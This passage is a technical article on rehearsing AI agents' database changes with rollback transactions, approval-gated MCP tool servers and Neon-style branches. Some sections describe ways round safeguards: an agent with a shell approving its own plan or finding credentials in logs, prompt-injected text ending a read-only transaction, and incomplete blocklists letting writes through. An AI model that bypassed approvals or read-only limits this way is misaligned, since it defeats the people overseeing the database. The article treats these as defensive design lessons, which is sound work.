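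Suppose the agent decides to delete the forty test orders instead of refunding them. The payments table still has test payments for these orders, and its rule that every payment must belong to an existing order is deferred until commit. In the rehearsal, the DELETE succeeds and reports 40 rows. The tool rolls it back, and the agent recommends the statement. In the real run, the DELETE succeeds again, but the commit fails.

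The line near the end of the rehearsal fixes this by switching all deferrable constraints to immediate checking. PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS* distinguishes these from constraints that a transaction can't defer. EDB's *SET CONSTRAINTS* explains that the switch applies retroactively, so PostgreSQL checks the outstanding changes while the command runs, and the command fails if any of them breaks a rule. The agent then learns about the orphaned payments in the rehearsal. The line has to come after the last write. If it came first, PostgreSQL would check each statement as it finished and could reject a valid series of changes halfway through.

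PostgreSQL has no such command for other work that waits for the commit. NOTIFY, for example, sends a message telling a waiting program that something has changed, but PostgreSQL delivers the message only when the transaction commits. If the shop's email program waits for a message about refunded orders, it receives none during the rehearsal. Customers therefore get no false emails, but the test also misses any fault in the email program. Code that frameworks such as Django run after a commit goes untested for the same reason.

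Other sessions can't see uncommitted changes, so the agent also can't use the rehearsal to test two sessions working at once. If it has changed how the shop reserves stock, it can confirm that one purchase works, but it can't check whether two customers can buy the last item at the same time.

Some commands, including VACUUM, CREATE DATABASE and CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY, cannot run inside a transaction block. CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY matters most to an agent because it is the normal way to add an index to a busy table. PostgreSQL Cookbook's *CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY* describes how PostgreSQL builds the index in two passes, waits between them for older transactions to finish, and lets other sessions write throughout. The command manages its own transactions and fails with code 25001 inside an existing transaction block. In *postgres index rebuild*, a 2017 answer on PostgreSQL's documentation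 mailing list, Taveira explained that this is because some of the command's phases are not easy to roll back.

The agent can rehearse a plain CREATE INDEX instead. This shows whether the index is valid and whether it speeds up a query, but it isn't the command that production will run. It also makes every customer who places an order wait while PostgreSQL builds the index, which can take minutes on a table with millions of rows. Even a rehearsal that doesn't involve indexes can delay a colleague's CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY, which may have to wait for the agent's open transaction to end. A branch is therefore a better place for work on indexes.

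The refusals are harmless as long as the tool passes on the error. If the tool reacts to code 25001 by rerunning the command outside the transaction, it no longer works as a sandbox, because it can't roll back the command's changes.

### MySQL, Oracle and SQL Server

A tool that is safe on PostgreSQL can be dangerous on another database. The biggest difference concerns schema changes. Suppose the agent runs these statements:

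```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded';
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN refund_reason varchar(100);
ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL undoes both the update and the new column. MySQL commits the open transaction before it runs the ALTER TABLE, and the new column is permanent too. The ROLLBACK then has nothing to undo, so all 10,000 orders stay refunded, and MySQL gives no error. Oracle's syntax differs slightly, but it also commits before and after each schema change. The first commit stands even if the schema change then fails during execution. SQL Server, like PostgreSQL, rolls back most schema changes, though it refuses a few commands, such as CREATE DATABASE, inside a transaction.

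| | PostgreSQL | MySQL (InnoDB tables) | Oracle | SQL Server |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| ALTER TABLE in an open transaction | Rolls back with the rest | Commits the earlier work | Commits the earlier work | Rolls back with the rest |
| TRUNCATE in an open transaction | Rolls back with the rest | Commits the earlier work | Commits the earlier work | Rolls back with the rest |
| Automatic row numbers after a rollback | Stay used | Stay used | Stay used | Stay used |
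| Reading a row that the rehearsal has changed | Returns the old value | Returns the old value | Returns the old value | Waits, under the traditional default |

TRUNCATE looks like an ordinary deletion, and an agent may well choose it over DELETE to empty a table because it is faster. On MySQL and Oracle, however, TRUNCATE commits implicitly, so a later rollback cannot restore the rows. A rollback tool for these databases has to recognise and reject every statement that commits implicitly, and there are many, including a second BEGIN in MySQL.

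All four databases leave gaps in automatic numbering, for much the same reason as PostgreSQL. Before version 8.0, however, MySQL could reuse numbers from a rolled-back insert after a restart, because it kept the counter only in memory and recalculated it from the table.

Databases differ more in how much their locks hold up other users. In SQL Server's traditional configuration, a query waits for a row that another transaction has changed, so the refund rehearsal would also delay customers who only want to look at an order. Once one statement has taken about 5,000 locks on a table, SQL Server also tries to replace them with a single lock on the whole table. The UPDATE without the filter would easily trigger this. An administrator can set SQL Server to read old row versions instead of waiting, and Microsoft's Azure SQL Database does so by default.

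In MySQL, even the correct statement can block new orders. Under the default settings, an UPDATE locks every row it examines, not just those it changes. If the `is_test` column has no index, MySQL has to examine the whole table to find the test orders. The agent still gets the correct count of 40, but MySQL locks all 10,000 rows and customers can't place orders until the tool rolls back.

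## Tool servers that preview an agent's SQL and roll it back

A program other than the agent should send BEGIN before the agent's statements and ROLLBACK after them. A tool server can do this, and developers have published several for PostgreSQL. They differ most in what they do after the rollback, when somebody wants to run the statement for real.

### Dry runs for one statement or a whole file

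Teja-sudo's server has dry-run tools for single statements and whole files, and both skip statements that the server can't safely roll back. According to the README in Pkg Stats' *PostgreSQL MCP Server*, these include commands that can't run inside a transaction and statements that explicitly call `nextval` or `setval`. If the skipped statement reads or changes rows, the agent gets PostgreSQL's query plan instead. This prevents the accident in which a dry run resets the order counter, but only when the call appears in the statement itself. If a statement fires a trigger that calls `setval`, the server still runs the statement. An ordinary INSERT still uses up order numbers. The README includes a warning about this, although its comparison table lists the dry run as using none.

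When the server rehearses a file, it doesn't count skipped statements as failures. A migration that builds an index with CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY can therefore pass the rehearsal even though the server never tried to build the index. The report gives the number of skipped statements, so somebody has to read that number as well as the overall verdict.

The bigger weakness is that the dry run is optional. The same agent also has tools that execute SQL directly and that begin and commit transactions, so it can dry-run the UPDATE with the filter and then execute it without the filter. By default, the server allows every kind of SQL operation, although its README includes a Claude Code review with a score of 9.5 out of 10 and praise for the server's "Security by Default". An administrator can tell agents, in a note attached to the production database, to run only read queries, but this is an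 instruction to the model, like Lemkin's code freeze. The read-only access mode is a separate setting.

### From preview to commit in sw-postgres-mcp

A server by jpka, in *sw-postgres-mcp*, ties the real write to the rehearsal. Of its eight tools, three read, four only preview a change, and one, `execute_plan`, commits a change that the agent has already previewed. The design assumes an agent that means well but makes mistakes, and in particular one that writes valid SQL with too wide a scope. The refund job would go like this:

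1. The agent calls `update_rows` with the table, the new status, the filter and a reason. If the filter is missing, the server refuses, unless the agent has also set an option confirming that it means the whole table.
2. The server runs the UPDATE in a transaction, records the exact row count and a sample of the changed rows, and rolls back.
3. The agent receives these results and a *plan token*, a code that works once and expires after 60 seconds by default. The server links the token to a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the statement and its parameters.
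4. If the preview changed more than 100 rows, a person has to approve the plan. If it changed more than 10,000, the server refuses and issues no token.
5. The agent calls `execute_plan` with the token, the statement and the parameters. The server computes the hash again and refuses if it differs. It then runs the statement a second time and commits only if it affects the same rows as before.

The hash prevents a switch between preview and execution. An agent that previewed the filtered UPDATE can't use its token for the unfiltered one.

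The correct refund changes 40 rows, so the agent can commit it without asking anyone. If the agent leaves out the filter and confirms that it means the whole table, the preview returns exactly 10,000 rows. The server refuses only changes of more than 10,000 rows, so it asks a person to decide.

A row count is only a rough measure of damage. A hundred wrongly refunded orders may cost the shop more than 5,000 wrong product tags. The limits also apply to each statement separately, so an agent could update 4,000 rows in forty batches of 100 without any approval. jpka requires a person's approval for every schema change, regardless of row count, because dropping an empty table affects no rows but can still break the application. However, the preview runs the change on the live database before anyone has approved it, so an ALTER TABLE on the orders table takes its exclusive lock and can hold up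 the shop.

The person approves or rejects the plan on a web page that is available only on the server's own machine. The page displays the statement, the agent's reason, the row count and the sample. For an update, the sample contains the rows after the change, so the approver sees orders marked "refunded" without their previous statuses. Teja-sudo's dry run returns the rows from both before and after the change, which makes a wrong change easier to spot. The 60-second limit also applies to plans waiting for approval, which leaves very little time to notice the request, open the page and think about it. An administrator can extend the limit, but then more can change in the database between preview and execution.

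The agent has no approval tool, but before version 0.4.0 it could have approved its own plan if it could run shell commands. According to Socket's *sw-postgres-mcp*, the approval page in version 0.3.1 had no password of its own. jpka explains that before 0.4.0, another program on the same machine could approve a plan if it had the plan token. The agent receives that token with the preview. Version 0.4.0 added a separate credential for the page, which the server prints when it starts. An agent with a shell may still find that credential in a log, or find the database password in the server's configuration file and bypass the server.

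The server records every preview, approval, refusal and execution in a log table. The server's database account can add rows to this table but can't change or delete them, so the agent can't use the server to alter the record of what it did. The log stores each parameter's type and length instead of its value, which keeps customers' details out of the log but can make it harder to work out later which rows a wrong statement changed.

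Each preview covers a single statement, and the server can't combine two writes into one plan, which is a problem for the refund job. The shop's trigger restocks 80 items that never left the warehouse, so the agent needs to refund the orders and correct the stock together. With this server it has to preview and commit the two writes separately, and the second may fail after the first has succeeded. Teja-sudo's file tool can test both in one transaction.

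Other servers don't run the statement in the preview. PerSQL's *Propose / apply* describes a hosted service that counts the rows matching the filter and returns that count, the query plan and a token. The count is accurate at that moment, but the preview can't reveal a violated constraint or a trigger's effects, because the service hasn't made the change. The service gives no count for some statements, such as an INSERT that takes its rows from a query. PerSQL ties the token to the credential that requested it, so the agent that proposed a change also applies it. A person is therefore asked to approve the change only if the program around the agent requests approval, or if separate approval rules block the change when the agent applies it.

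| | Teja-sudo's server | sw-postgres-mcp | PerSQL |
| - | - | - | - |
| Preview | Runs the statement and rolls it back | Runs the statement and rolls it back | Counts matching rows without running the statement |
| Evidence | Exact count, rows before and after, errors | Exact count, rows after the change, errors | Count and query plan |
| Approval | None | A person, above 100 rows and for every schema change | Depends on the surrounding program and rules |
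| Commit | The agent can commit any statement | The agent can commit only what it previewed | The agent can apply the proposal, or use the ordinary query tool |

All this evidence comes from the developers' own documentation and tests. Socket counted 312 weekly downloads of sw-postgres-mcp, so few people can have tried it on a busy database.

### Forty rows previewed, fifty-five changed

Suppose the shop extends the token's life to ten minutes. The agent previews the refund at 14:00 and finds that it would change 40 rows. While a supervisor reviews it, the developers place 15 more test orders. The supervisor approves the refund at 14:05. A server that compares only the hash then runs the same statement, which now changes 55 rows.

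Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines it in agents generally. One of its proposals is to combine the tool that checks and the tool that acts, so that the model doesn't spend time reasoning between the two steps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that this and two other measures together reduced the share of executed runs with such flaws from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. A database can do better because it can make a change, check it and still undo it within one transaction.

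The simplest remedy is for the server to run the UPDATE in a transaction and commit only if the number of changed rows matches the 40 in the preview. The count has to come from the UPDATE itself because, under PostgreSQL's default settings, each statement reads a fresh snapshot. A SELECT can count 40 rows and the UPDATE right after it can change 55, even in the same transaction.

An equal count doesn't guarantee the same rows. If a developer removes the test flag from one order and adds it to another, the count stays at 40 but one of the orders is different. sw-postgres-mcp therefore compares a digest of the affected rows, which would detect the swap. The digest may still miss a change in the column that the statement overwrites. If an order moves from "paid" to "shipped" after the preview, the UPDATE still sets its status to "refunded", so a digest of the updated rows could be unchanged.

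The server can also save the identifiers of the previewed rows and use them in the real statement:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded'
WHERE id = ANY($1) AND is_test = true;
```

`$1` stands for the forty saved order numbers. The statement leaves the fifteen new orders unchanged and skips any order that has lost its test flag. Adding a condition on the old status would also exclude any order that has moved from "paid" to "shipped". New activity doesn't force a new approval, though somebody has to deal with the fifteen later orders separately. This method doesn't help with inserts, which have no existing rows to identify, and a list of several million numbers becomes unwieldy.

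PostgreSQL's stricter isolation levels can't connect the preview at 14:00 to the write at 14:05, because they only govern what happens during a transaction, and the preview's transaction has already ended. They help if the server keeps one transaction open for both. Corium, a small database project with design notes on cljdoc, has a particularly strict version, in which an explicit transaction reads a single fixed snapshot and fails to commit if the database has changed since. This would suit a database that rarely changes, but in a shop that takes an order every few seconds, a transaction that waits five minutes for a supervisor would almost never commit.

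Holding an ordinary PostgreSQL transaction open works, and Teja-sudo's transaction tools make it possible. The UPDATE runs once, the supervisor looks at the result, and the server commits that result instead of running the statement again. The fifteen later orders are unaffected because the UPDATE had already finished. However, the transaction keeps the forty rows locked and holds up vacuum while the supervisor reads. The locks are harmless on test orders, but on real orders they would block customers for five minutes.

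A program can check a write much faster than a supervisor can. pkg.go.dev's *postgres-mcp* (2026) describes a server that can run a custom check after a write but before its commit, and roll back if the check fails. The transaction stays open only while the check runs, and the example configuration allows a few seconds for that. However, the rule for the check must be set in advance. If the user asked for exactly forty refunds, the check can reject any other number, but a general rule such as "no more than 100 rows" would let all 55 through.

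Saved identifiers with a final count check seem best for a write that a person has to approve. The preview ends quickly, the supervisor can take as long as needed, and the real write can't include an order that wasn't in the preview.

### How the reference server lost its read-only protection

All of these protocols depend on the server controlling when the transaction ends. Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL server, which many people used to connect agents to their databases, lacked that control. It was supposed to give read-only access by beginning a read-only transaction, running the agent's query and then sending ROLLBACK. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports that text supplied by the agent could end that transaction early. Writes could then go through, and the server's ROLLBACK came too late to undo them.

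An agent can pass on harmful SQL even when the model hasn't made a mistake. If a shop connects a customer chatbot to its database, a customer can type a request that leads the agent to do this. Text that the agent reads in a document or web page can have the same effect, which is known as *prompt injection*.

The first release, on November 19, 2024, contained the flaw, and a security researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog found it independently and submitted a patch on April 1, 2025. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, released a fix on April 9, the day it received the patch. Anthropic fixed its source code on May 29 and archived the project but didn't publish a corrected package. In August 2025, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week.

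The mistake was to use a transaction to restrict access. PostgreSQL checks an account's permissions on every statement, inside or outside a transaction, and the account can't grant itself more. A transaction is a temporary state of the connection, and whoever sends commands on that connection can normally end it. An always-rollback server relies on a transaction in the same way, but a similar flaw could do more damage there because the server needs an account that can write in order to rehearse writes. A read-only server can log in with an account that has no write rights, so the flaw would do little harm to the tables.

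### Database roles as the outer boundary

PostgreSQL calls a database account a *role* and gives it rights with the GRANT command. Cockroach Labs' official guidance for the tool server of CockroachDB, a database that accepts PostgreSQL connections, treats these grants as the permission boundary. The server's settings determine which tools the agent gets, but the grants determine what any tool can do. The server can't tell whether the user wanted a call or malicious text induced it, so the grants also limit the damage from prompt injection. For example, an administrator can let the agent read, insert and update data but not delete it.

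By default, this server offers only tools that read data and sets every session to read-only. It rejects password logins unless the administrator allows them, because the program that runs the agent may be able to read the password.

Grants can't enforce a rehearsal, however. PostgreSQL has no right that allows an UPDATE only on condition that a rollback follows. A role that can rehearse the refund can also commit it, if the server's transaction fails. The administrator therefore has to choose grants whose worst result is tolerable without the rollback. For the refund job, they can be very narrow:

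```sql
CREATE ROLE refund_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO refund_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON orders TO refund_agent;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY test_orders_only ON orders
  TO refund_agent USING (is_test = true);
```

The agent can change only the status column, and the policy hides every real order from it. If it leaves out the filter, the UPDATE changes forty rows instead of 10,000. (Before switching on row-level security, the shop has to make sure that its own software owns the table or has a suitable policy, or the software will stop seeing the orders too.)

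A role this narrow can also reduce fidelity. A trigger function normally runs with the rights of whoever changed the row, so the shop's restocking trigger would fail in the rehearsal because `refund_agent` has no rights to the stock table. The same trigger works for the shop's own software. The administrator has to grant the missing right or have the trigger function run with its owner's rights.

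sw-postgres-mcp uses two roles. The one behind its reading tools can only read, so PostgreSQL itself rejects a write that reaches it. The one behind the previews and `execute_plan` can write and alter tables. By default the server refuses all writes until an administrator lists the permitted tables, but this list is part of the server's code and not a database grant. Matching grants would protect the other tables even if that code had a bug.

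### One statement per call, and a parser

The role limits the damage if the rollback fails. For the rollback to work, the server must prevent the agent's SQL from ending the transaction. Datadog's patch sends the SQL as a *prepared statement*, which PostgreSQL limits to one statement at a time. The patch also closes the connection after every call, because Datadog found that even with a restricted role, one call could change a setting on a shared connection and disrupt other users' queries.

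Limiting each call to one statement still lets an agent send COMMIT by itself. This is harmless if the server opens and closes a transaction around every call, because there is nothing to commit. But if the server holds a transaction open across several calls, COMMIT makes the earlier writes permanent, so the server has to check each statement before running it. The *postgres-mcp* server on pkg.go.dev does this with PostgreSQL's own parser, which lets it find a write nested inside another query. It always blocks commands that control transactions. Another 23 rules block statements such as DROP, TRUNCATE, and UPDATE or DELETE without a WHERE clause, unless an administrator allows them.

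These rules can't determine what a statement will do. `WHERE id > 0` satisfies the rule about filters but still selects every order. A SELECT can call a function that writes, and the parser can identify the function's name but not what it does. For this reason, jpka relies on the read-only role and uses a parser only as a second check.

AWS's PostgreSQL tool server had the same weakness. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), published on September 4, disclosed that the server's blocklist of forbidden inputs was incomplete, so crafted text could modify data despite the read-only mode. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed a second flaw in the same component, which might allow commands to run on the machine hosting a self-managed database. Version 1.1.7 fixes both. AWS calls a role with minimal rights the strongest control and treats the blocklist as an additional layer. Another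 server, documented on pkg.go.dev, classifies SQL with simple text patterns, and its developer also describes GRANT and REVOKE as the real enforcement.

A shop can also avoid accepting SQL from the agent. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (2026) contrasts a general tool that executes any query with *typed tools*, which have a fixed purpose and fixed parameters. A tool named `refund_test_orders` would contain the correct UPDATE and its filter, and the agent could only choose when to call it. This is safer and easier to test, but a developer has to foresee the task and write the tool. Typed tools therefore suit a monthly refund job much better than a one-off migration.

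Some checks on schema changes don't need a live connection. boringSQL presents a tool called dryrun, which executes nothing. Someone with production access exports the table structures and statistics to a file, usually of 200 to 500 kB, and the agent works from that. In one example, the agent wants to make the email column of a customer table compulsory. The file shows that the table has 100,000 rows and that some emails are missing, so the agent fills those in first, then adds the rule in two steps that avoid a long exclusive lock. A rolled-back ALTER TABLE would also have revealed the missing emails, but only after locking the live table. The file goes out of date, though, and contains no rows to test the migration on.

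## Neon and storage clones: copying a PostgreSQL database without copying its data

An agent needs its own copy of the database if it has to test a migration on real rows, commit it and then run the shop's software against the result. Neon uses the write-ahead log to make such a copy without duplicating the data. Xata, TigerData and PostgresAI's DBLab instead share the data underneath PostgreSQL, in the disk or the file system. PostgreSQL 18 can make a similar copy by itself on some file systems.

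### How Neon separates PostgreSQL from its data

An ordinary PostgreSQL server runs queries and keeps the data files on a disk attached to the same machine. Neon splits these jobs between a *compute*, which is a running copy of PostgreSQL that executes queries but holds no lasting data, and a separate storage service. Vanlightly (2023), who had access to the company's engineers, notes in *Neon* that other cloud databases had already made this split to survive disk failures. Neon added computes that shut down completely when idle. It also added storage that never overwrites old data, which makes branches possible.

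PostgreSQL stores tables and indexes in 8 kB units called *pages*. When an UPDATE changes a row, PostgreSQL changes the page in memory and creates a log record that identifies the page. An ordinary server writes this record to its local disk. On Neon, the compute node sends it over the network to several servers called *safekeepers*, and the transaction counts as committed once enough of them have acknowledged it (Soto, 2026, *WAL + S3*). The stored pages don't have to be updated before the client gets its answer.

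Other servers, called *pageservers*, receive the log from the safekeepers and organise it into files. *Deep dive into Neon storage engine* (Linnakangas, 2023) describes two kinds of file. *Delta layers* contain changes, and *image layers* contain complete pages as they stood at one moment. The pageservers create and delete these files but never edit them, and upload them to cheap bulk storage such as Amazon S3.

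Every log record has a *log sequence number* (LSN), which only increases. When the compute needs a page that isn't in memory or on its local disk, it sends the pageserver the page's identifier and an LSN. The pageserver finds the latest complete image of the page at or before that LSN, applies the later changes up to the LSN, and returns the result. Production's compute always requests the latest version, but a request for the page as it stood four hours ago works the same way.

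Reading from S3 can take hundreds of milliseconds, which would be far too slow for a checkout. Soto writes that queries never read from S3 directly. Only the pageserver does, and only when it lacks the files to rebuild a page.

### A branch as a second timeline

Neon creates a branch by recording its parent database and the LSN at which the two separate, without copying any pages. They share the same history up to that LSN. After that, the agent's changes to the branch go into the branch's own log, which starts empty and is separate from the parent's.

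Here is what might happen to one page of the orders table, with simplified log positions:

| Log position | Production | Branch |
| - | - | - |
| 800 | Complete image of the page | Shared |
| 900 | A customer pays for an order | Shared |
| 1000 | Neon creates the branch | Branch begins |
| 1010 | | The agent refunds a test order |
| 1020 | A customer cancels an order | |

When the agent reads this page, the pageserver takes the image from position 800 and applies the payment from 900 and the agent's refund from 1010. It leaves out the cancellation at 1020 because the branch includes its parent's changes only up to 1000. When the shop's website reads the same page, the pageserver applies the payment and the cancellation to the image, but not the refund.

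A transaction still open at position 1000 has no commit record in the shared part of the log, so the branch treats it as rolled back, even if it commits in production a second later.

A branch can also start from an earlier point in time, as long as Neon still has the history. If the unfiltered UPDATE from the first section ran at 14:05, the shop can create a branch as of 14:04, read the old statuses there and copy them back into production. Rewinding the live database instead would lose the orders placed since then.

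Soto mentions tens of millions of layers, too many for the pageserver to search through each time it needs an old version of a page. Neon therefore keeps a tree index that gives the right layer for each page. The index also uses copy-on-write. When a new layer arrives, Neon copies only the few tree nodes that have to change and keeps the old ones. The old tree still works for earlier positions, so finding the right layer for an old page takes about as long as for a current one.

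Rebuilding the page adds further work. Ang and colleagues point out that if a page is in neither the compute's memory nor its local disk, the compute has to fetch it over the network, and a chain of log records may have to be replayed on an old image. They summarise the design as replacing copying at write time with reconstruction at read time.

### One migration on a Neon branch

The shop wants to record when it refunded each order. An agent has to add a column, fill it in for 600 orders that customers have already had refunded, and build an index on it. CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY doesn't work in an always-rollback transaction, so the agent uses a branch:

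1. The software around the agent creates a branch of production. It can use the current state or a chosen LSN, as in the code samples in Alchemy's *Branch*, the documentation of a tool for managing cloud services from code. It can also set a time at which Neon deletes the branch, in case the agent crashes and never does so.
2. Neon starts a compute for the branch, which has its own address. The software gives the agent this address but keeps the key that creates and deletes branches.
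3. The agent connects and runs its migration, and each statement commits on the branch:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN refunded_at timestamptz;

UPDATE orders SET refunded_at = p.returned_at
FROM payments p
WHERE p.order_id = orders.id AND orders.status = 'refunded';

CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY orders_refunded_at
  ON orders (refunded_at);
```

4. The agent starts a test copy of the shop's software with the branch's address. The software opens its own connections and finds the new column.
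5. The refund report crashes. The shop refunded 25 of the 600 orders with vouchers, which are in a different table, so those orders have no date. The agent adds a statement that takes the missing dates from the vouchers, and the report works.
6. The software resets the branch, and the agent runs the corrected script from the beginning. If the tests pass again, the software deletes the branch, and somebody runs the script on production.

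The reset in the last step is easy to skip, but it's worth doing because by step 5 the agent has patched a half-migrated database, so it has tested the fix but not the complete script that production will run. Databricks' *Branches* explains that a reset brings a branch up to date with its parent and leaves its connection details unchanged, so the agent can keep using the same address. (Databricks bought Neon in May 2025 and also offers the database under the name Lakebase.) The reset discards everything the agent did on the branch and brings in any orders that customers have placed since the branch began. If the shop has refunded three more orders in the meantime, the script now has to handle 603.

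Resets only work from parent to child. Databricks tells users to apply schema changes, such as the new column, to production with ordinary migration tools. The shop could run the same three or four statements by hand.

An agent can undo a smaller mistake without a full reset. Soto describes pointing a branch back to the LSN just before the bad statement, which keeps the agent's earlier work. This resembles rolling back to a savepoint, but it also works after the statement has committed.

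The agent can also leave the branch and return later. Linnakangas says Neon shuts down a compute after five minutes of inactivity and starts a new one at the next connection, and Soto says the restart takes a few hundred milliseconds. Committed tables remain, and the branch holds no locks in production while the agent is away. But session settings and temporary tables disappear with the old compute, so an agent that relies on them must recreate them.

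While the branch exists, its storage bill depends on whether it has an expiry date as well as on how much data the agent changes. When the agent changes 1 GB on a branch of a 100 GB database, Databricks charges for about 1 GB if the branch has an expiry date, and for the full 100 GB if it is set never to expire.

### Copying blocks underneath PostgreSQL

Xata and TigerData, like Neon, share unchanged data between branches, and Xata does it with an unmodified PostgreSQL. Neon therefore overstates its case when it argues that branching PostgreSQL properly requires a new architecture and that other platforms duplicate whole instances or snapshots behind the scenes.

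Branches share data through the storage beneath the database, which PostgreSQL uses like an ordinary disk. This storage divides the disk into blocks, typically of 4 to 64 kB, and keeps a list for each branch of where its blocks are. A new branch gets a copy of its parent's list, so it starts out pointing to the same blocks. The first time PostgreSQL writes to a block on the branch, the storage writes the new version elsewhere and updates that branch's list.

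Ang and colleagues describe how Xata and TigerData do this. Xata spreads the blocks over a cluster of fast networked disks and gives each branch its own index of the blocks. TigerData uses a distributed block store named Fluid Storage, in which a fork records its parent's blocks and adds only those it modifies. In both cases, a new PostgreSQL server has to start on the branch's disk before the agent can connect.

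Xata's *Postgres your agents create for themselves* advertises a branch with real data in about three seconds, but BranchBench's measurements, covered in a separate section, were much less favourable. DAPLab's *Branchable databases aren't ready for agentic workloads* (2026) reports that neither Xata nor TigerData ran reliably enough in the March 2026 experiments to support meaningful conclusions. Xata's tool server lets agents run only read queries by default, so somebody has to allow writes before an agent can test a migration on its branch.

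DBLab, an open-source program from PostgresAI, puts the clones on a separate machine. It keeps one full copy of the production database there, takes snapshots of it, and uses the copy-on-write features of a file system such as ZFS to make clones from a snapshot. Each clone runs in its own container. Ten agents can each have a clone, and the organisation still pays for only one full copy because the clones share it. The clones start from the latest snapshot, so they may be some hours behind production.

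PostgreSQL 18 needs no extra product, only a file system that can clone files, such as XFS or Btrfs:

```sql
SET file_copy_method = clone;
CREATE DATABASE shop_test TEMPLATE shop STRATEGY = FILE_COPY;
```

This creates a database named `shop_test` that initially shares its disk blocks with `shop`, but nobody else may be connected to `shop` while PostgreSQL makes the clone. An online shop is always connected to its database, so the administrator has to disconnect the website first and abort its unfinished work. That might be acceptable once, at night, but probably not every time an agent tries something. The administrator can instead clone a second copy that no application uses, although this copy takes up the full space and gradually goes out of date.

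The clone also has to be on the same PostgreSQL server as its source, which makes it a rather weak sandbox. An agent's heavy query on `shop_test` takes processor time and memory from the website, and if the agent fills the disk, production stops as well. PostgreSQL roles belong to the whole server, so an agent that changes a role's password on the clone changes it for production too. (On Lakebase, changes to roles and grants on one branch don't affect the others.) The two databases' addresses differ only in the name at the end, so an agent that connects to `shop` instead of `shop_test` is in production, unless the administrator has removed its right to connect there.

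| | Neon | Xata and TigerData | DBLab | PostgreSQL 18 cloning |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| What the systems share | Log history and pages | Storage blocks | File system blocks | File system blocks |
| Where the copy runs | Its own compute | Its own PostgreSQL server | A container on a separate machine | The same server as the source |
| Starting point | Now, or a past moment in the kept history | The parent's disk | The latest snapshots | Now |
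| Effect on production's connections | None | None | None | All must close |

### How a small edit can copy most of a table

Copying whole blocks is wasteful when an agent changes a few rows in many places. The amount depends on the fraction of rows that change, *f*, and the number of rows in a block, *r*. If the changes fall at random, any one row stays unchanged with probability 1 − *f*, and all the rows in a block stay unchanged with probability (1 − *f*)^*r*. The storage has to copy every other block, so the share it copies is about:

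1 − (1 − *f*)^*r*

With 1% of the rows changed and 100 rows per block, (1 − 0.01)^100 is about 0.37. The storage therefore copies 63% of the table's blocks for a change to 1% of its rows. Larger blocks make this worse. For rows of 200 bytes, like the shop's orders, an 8 kB block holds about 40 rows and a 64 kB block about 320:

| Rows changed | 40 rows per block | 100 rows per block | 320 rows per block |
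| - | - | - | - |
| 0.1% | 4% | 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 33% | 63% | 96% |
| 10% | 99% | Nearly all | Nearly all |

If an agent corrects 1% of the orders in a 20 GB table of 100 million, scattered at random, it changes 200 MB of rows. A system with 8 kB blocks copies about 6.6 GB, and one with 64 kB blocks copies about 19 GB. If twenty agents each try the correction on their own branches, the 64 kB system needs 384 GB, nearly as much as twenty full copies of the table. Blocks smaller than 8 kB don't help much, because PostgreSQL writes whole 8 kB pages.

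The formula assumes that the changed rows are scattered, but they are often close together. If the developers placed all forty test orders on the same afternoon, the orders are probably stored together on one or two pages. A correction to last week's orders also touches only a small part of the table. The changed rows are more likely to be scattered when a change selects customers by something unrelated to when they ordered, such as their postcode.

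PostgreSQL also makes the real figure somewhat higher than the formula's result. An UPDATE marks the old row version as replaced, which changes its page, and may have to put the new version on a different page. Indexes can need new entries too. But a branch copies each block only once, so if the agent repeats the correction on the same branch, most of the blocks it needs are already copied.

Neon stores the agent's changes as log records, so the same correction adds only roughly 200 MB plus overhead to the branch. Reads take more work, though, because a pageserver must apply the changes to about a third of the table's 8 kB pages when the agent reads them. Once Neon creates new images of these pages in the background, it stores whole pages as well, but the branch may have been deleted by then.

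Some migrations eliminate the storage savings of all these designs. Changing the order number from a 32-bit to a 64-bit integer makes PostgreSQL rewrite the entire table, so the branch has to store all 20 GB again.

### What the branch reproduces

A new branch starts with the parent's rows, tables, indexes, constraints and triggers. It also has the statistics PostgreSQL uses to plan queries, because these are kept in ordinary tables. The agent can therefore find real duplicates, see the constraint errors its writes cause and, given the same settings, usually get the same query plans as in production. Neon also offers schema-only branches, but the agent can't use them to find the 25 voucher refunds because they contain no rows.

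PostgreSQL counts activity such as how often queries use each index, and it resets these counts when it starts after a crash or from a backup, so a branch often starts without production's counts. An agent that checks a branch for unused indexes to remove may see every index as unused, including one that production needs for fast checkout queries.

The branch has no customers. The agent's ALTER TABLE gets its exclusive lock immediately, whereas in production it could get stuck behind a slow report and hold up the website. In this respect an always-rollback transaction is more realistic, but only because it puts the real website at risk. (Tests on clones under artificial load come up in the section on PGAIBench.)

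Query times on a branch can mislead in either direction. A new compute starts with nothing in memory, and Neon (2026) notes that even a routine restart can slow queries until the caches refill. The agent may reject a good index because its first test query was slow. If it repeats the query, the later runs may be faster than in production, because the data is now in memory and no customers are competing for the processor. A branch's compute can also be smaller or larger than production's.

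Each Neon branch has its own compute, which is why Neon's *The building blocks* promises "no noisy neighbors", but the branches share a storage service. Databricks states that creating a branch has no effect on production's performance. It also says that it gives a protected branch, normally production, priority in the storage cache, so branches evidently compete for that cache to some extent, and an agent's branch has lower priority.

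A new branch doesn't come with copies of production's read replicas either. If the shop's website reads from a replica, a migration that writes 20 GB of log may leave the replica minutes behind, so customers may see old orders. The agent won't see this delay on the branch unless it adds replicas and tests them.

Finally, a branch matches production only at the moment of branching or reset. A branch that an agent has used for two days without a reset lacks the last two days of orders and any schema changes colleagues have made in that time. Thoughtworks' *Part 3*, an article on database development with branches, therefore overstates their benefit when it claims that they remove drift between test environments and production.

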